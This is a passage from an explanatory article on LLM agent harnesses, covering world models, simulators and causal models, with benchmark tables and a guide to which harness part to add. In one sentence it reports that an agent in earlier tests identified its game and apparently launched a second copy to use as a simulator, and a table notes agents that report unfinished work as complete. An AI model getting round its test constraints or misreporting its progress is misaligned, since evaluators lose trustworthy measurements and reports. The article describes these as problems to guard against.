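| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 (63) | 51.16 (54) | 58.35 (138) | 65.64 (205) |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 (68) | 69.70 (74) | 73.09 (163) | 74.78 (222) |

Verification scored highest in every row, 0.62 to 8.56 points above the simplification version. It used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as text notes. Simplification helped the executable version in three rows but hurt it with the weakest model setting, perhaps because the agent kept reorganizing a program that was not yet correct.

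Requiring an executable model without the other additions lowered the score in three of the four settings. Agents using the text version could also write and run scripts at any time, so this result isn't evidence against using code. More likely, maintaining a complete simulator took effort away from playing the game. Schwoebel's verified program matched the true rules of its simulated world, but the model that wrote it had those rules in writing, while Rodionov's agents had to discover the rules of their game.

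Increasing reasoning effort was often a better use of tokens than adding another part. Moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra high effort raised the score of the version with text notes by 13.66 points and used only 8% more tokens. With both models, the text version at extra high effort outscored the verification version at high effort and used fewer tokens. With GPT-5.5, the text version scored 72.51 against 65.64 for the verification version and used a third as many tokens.

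The exact margins are unreliable because each version played each game only once per setting. With GPT-5.5 at extra high effort, the verification version got stuck on a wrong idea in one game and scored 4.76, compared with 85.93 on the same game at high effort. Scoring 85.93 again would have raised its average over the 25 games by more than three points, which is larger than two of its four leads over simplification. Verification's first place in all four settings is better evidence, because it would happen in only one of 256 such studies if the four versions were equally good and the settings were independent.

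The study doesn't show that replay alone produced that lead, because the verification version also received the fixed layout, templates and other tools, and no version had verification without simplification. Rodionov later added a prompt for a struggling agent to consider what it has overlooked, and the verification version's score rose from 74.78 to 82.01. But the new version also had faster game software and played each game only once, so the prompt may not have caused the increase.

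Other parts of the study are worth copying. If a technical fault ruined one game, Rodionov discarded the whole set of 25 and started again. Struggling agents play for longer and have more chances to be interrupted, so replacing only the interrupted games would tend to remove bad results. Rodionov also blocked web access and hid the games' names. In earlier tests, an agent had learned which game it was playing, and one had apparently started a second copy of the game to use as a simulator.

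The newer GPT-5.6 Sol needed the extra parts even less. At extra high effort, the text version scored 92.34 and left five of 183 levels unfinished, while the verification version scored 98.97 and finished them all. At maximum effort, both versions finished every level, and the text version scored 95.97 to the verification version's 98.77. Similarly, La Malfa's PDDL system greatly improved GPT-5.4's plans but barely improved Gemini 3 Flash's.

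At maximum effort, the text version took 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline. The verification version took 7,758, a saving of 2,353 actions over the text version, but used 3.4 times as many tokens. The extra tokens would be hard to justify in a computer game, where an action uses almost no resources, but easily justified if each action were a laboratory experiment.

All of these games are public, and both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after them, so their training data may include some of the games. The follow-up used newer versions of the harness, which makes its scores hard to compare with those in the table. Nobody has run these agents on the benchmark's private games, where text notes might not be enough.

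### A simulator that most agents used badly

A world model can fail to help because its predictions are wrong or because the agent uses them badly. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) removed the first problem by giving agents a copy of the environment. An agent could try actions in the copy, see images of the result, and then decide what to do in the original.

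Nine vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, were tested on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake with holes in it, finding an object in a building, moving things with a robot arm, and solving Sokoban puzzles. In separate conditions, each model had no access to the simulator, could choose to use it, or was told to use it before every action.

| Model | No simulator | Optional simulator | Required simulator | Attempts that used the optional simulator |
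|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |

The optional simulator lowered the success rate of six models, made no difference to one, and raised the other two by a point or two. Requiring its use made all nine worse. The models used a simulator even less when the task was answering questions about pictures and the simulator was a video generator, which GPT-5 never used.

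Qian and colleagues found three places where the process broke down:

- Choosing what to simulate: agents tended to test one guess, looking for confirmation, when they could have compared several options.
- Interpreting the result: some misread the predicted images or kept their original belief despite them.
- Acting on it: agents went round in loops, or planned again and again without making progress.

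Attempts with more simulations also succeeded less often, but the simulations may not have caused the failures. An agent is likely to ask for more of them when a task is already going badly.

Some of the harm from required use probably came from the test's rules, which counted each simulation as one of the 15 turns allowed in an attempt. GPT-4o-mini averaged 12.3 simulations in attempts that lasted 14.4 turns, which left it about two turns to act. A developer whose simulator takes little compute could allow many more turns and might see less harm.

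Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the optional simulator in only 0.3% of its navigation attempts. Yet when the simulator was available, 15.3% of its attempts changed from failure to success and 15.7% from success to failure. Because the model rarely used the simulator, the longer prompt or chance must have caused nearly all of these changes. Comparisons should therefore record whether the agent used the new part.

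GPT-5 did do better with the simulator on the frozen lake, where falling into a hole ends the attempt. Its success rate was 77% without the simulator, 89% when using it was optional and 91% when using it was required. This fits the argument for saving prediction for steps the agent can't undo.

These results are a reason not to rely on a model to use a simulator well. A harness can instead simulate every candidate action itself and compare the outcomes, as WebDreamer does. Qian's team recommends comparing several possibilities but did not test that approach. They also tested models that are now old and left out Gemini and Claude to save money.

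### Predictions that fail when the agent acts

A world model can predict past records accurately and still mislead an agent about its own actions. Suppose a company's staff give refunds mostly to angry customers, and its records don't mention anyone's mood. The figures are invented:

| Customers who stayed | With a refund | Without a refund |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 32 of 80 (40%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
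| Calm | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Everyone | 50 of 100 (50%) | 68 of 100 (68%) |

Refunds help keep both kinds of customer. But a model trained on the records is fitted only to the last row, so it predicts that refunds drive people away. An agent that relies on this model will refuse refunds that would have kept customers.

Song and Cai (2027) prove in *When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* that more records of the same kind can't remove this error. In the simplest linear case, the model's mean squared error when the agent acts is at least γ²*m*². Here γ is the strength of the hidden factor's effect on the outcome, and *m* is the difference between the factor's average when past decision-makers chose an action and its average when the agent chooses that action for its own reasons.

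Song and Cai's system, CausalCompose, divides a task into modules, such as payment and delivery. It records which actions in one module lead to changes in another and keeps the links for which it finds repeated evidence. Before the agent acts, the system uses these links to check prerequisites and predict effects in other modules. Song and Cai tested it on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game, and on the shop and airline tasks from τ-bench.

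| World model | Household tasks | Shop | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.79% | 38.10% | 18.19% |
| Learned from sequences of events | 37.31% | 33.33% | 33.33% |
| Given the true causal links | 42.54% | 52.38% | 23.81% |
| CausalCompose | 49.55% | 54.86% | 39.05% |

The model that learned from sequences did worse than no world model on two of the three sets of tasks, so a builder should always test a version without a world model. CausalCompose did best on all three sets and cost little. In the shop, it made about one more model call per task than the sequence model, which raised the cost from 1.12 to 1.19 cents.

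CausalCompose also beat the version that received the true causal links, so better links can't be the whole explanation. How the agent used the information seems to have mattered at least as much. In a separate τ-bench test, highlighting the current goal raised the success rate from 45% to 75% for an agent with the true links, and from 45% to 60% for one with links the system had discovered. Song and Cai do not report what highlighting the goal does for an agent with no world model. If it helps that agent as much, a developer could get most of the benefit with a one-line change to the prompt.

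The shop scores are also less precise than they look. The first three match 8, 7 and 11 successes in 21 tasks, so the sample was probably very small. If so, one task could change a score by almost five points. The paper describes results without confidence intervals as "targeted diagnostic comparisons".

Hidden causes are mainly a problem in records of human decisions, because people react to things that nobody writes down. A language-model agent chooses actions based on its context, which the harness can save in full. If the world model receives the same information, nothing that influenced the agent's choice is hidden from it. With human records, a developer can add the missing facts or, where it is safe, have the agent choose some actions at random and observe the results.

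### Which part to add

A part is most likely to help if it addresses a mistake the agent makes. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) tested improvements to four parts of a harness for a small model playing ALFWorld. Only the part that handled control and reflection clearly helped, raising the success rate by 11.9 percentage points. The model could already phrase its actions and make a reasonable plan. But it repeated failed actions, tried to take things out of closed containers and stopped too early, and better control corrected those mistakes.

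The choice of part can therefore follow from the failed runs:

1. Measure the current model alone, then with more reasoning and, if there is a reliable check, with plain retries. Stop if the result is good enough.
2. Read several dozen failed runs and note the first mistake in each.
3. Add the part that addresses the most common first mistake.
4. Compare the two versions on new tasks, and keep the part only if the gain is worth the cost.
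5. Repeat from step 2. When the model changes, test whether the agent still needs each part.

| First mistake | Part to try |
|---|---|
| The agent takes an action whose preconditions don't hold | A program that checks each action and returns the error |
| Its record of the state no longer matches the real one | A harness that supplies the true state at every step |
| It stops too early or reports unfinished work as complete | A separate goal test that the result must pass |
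| It forgets a rule during a long run | Rules stored outside the context, which the harness puts back after each compaction |
| It keeps repeating an action that has failed | A record of failed actions and a prompt to try something else |
| It expects the wrong result, and someone can write down the rules | A world model in code, tested against records |
| It expects the wrong result, and nobody can write down the rules | A real trial if the agent can undo the action; otherwise a prediction from a language model and a person's approval |
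| It thinks of a good step but chooses a worse one | Step scores, then search if the agent can return to earlier states |
| Its plans contain errors that a program can find | A loop that returns the errors for repair |
| It makes occasional random slips in a long routine | Several votes on each step |
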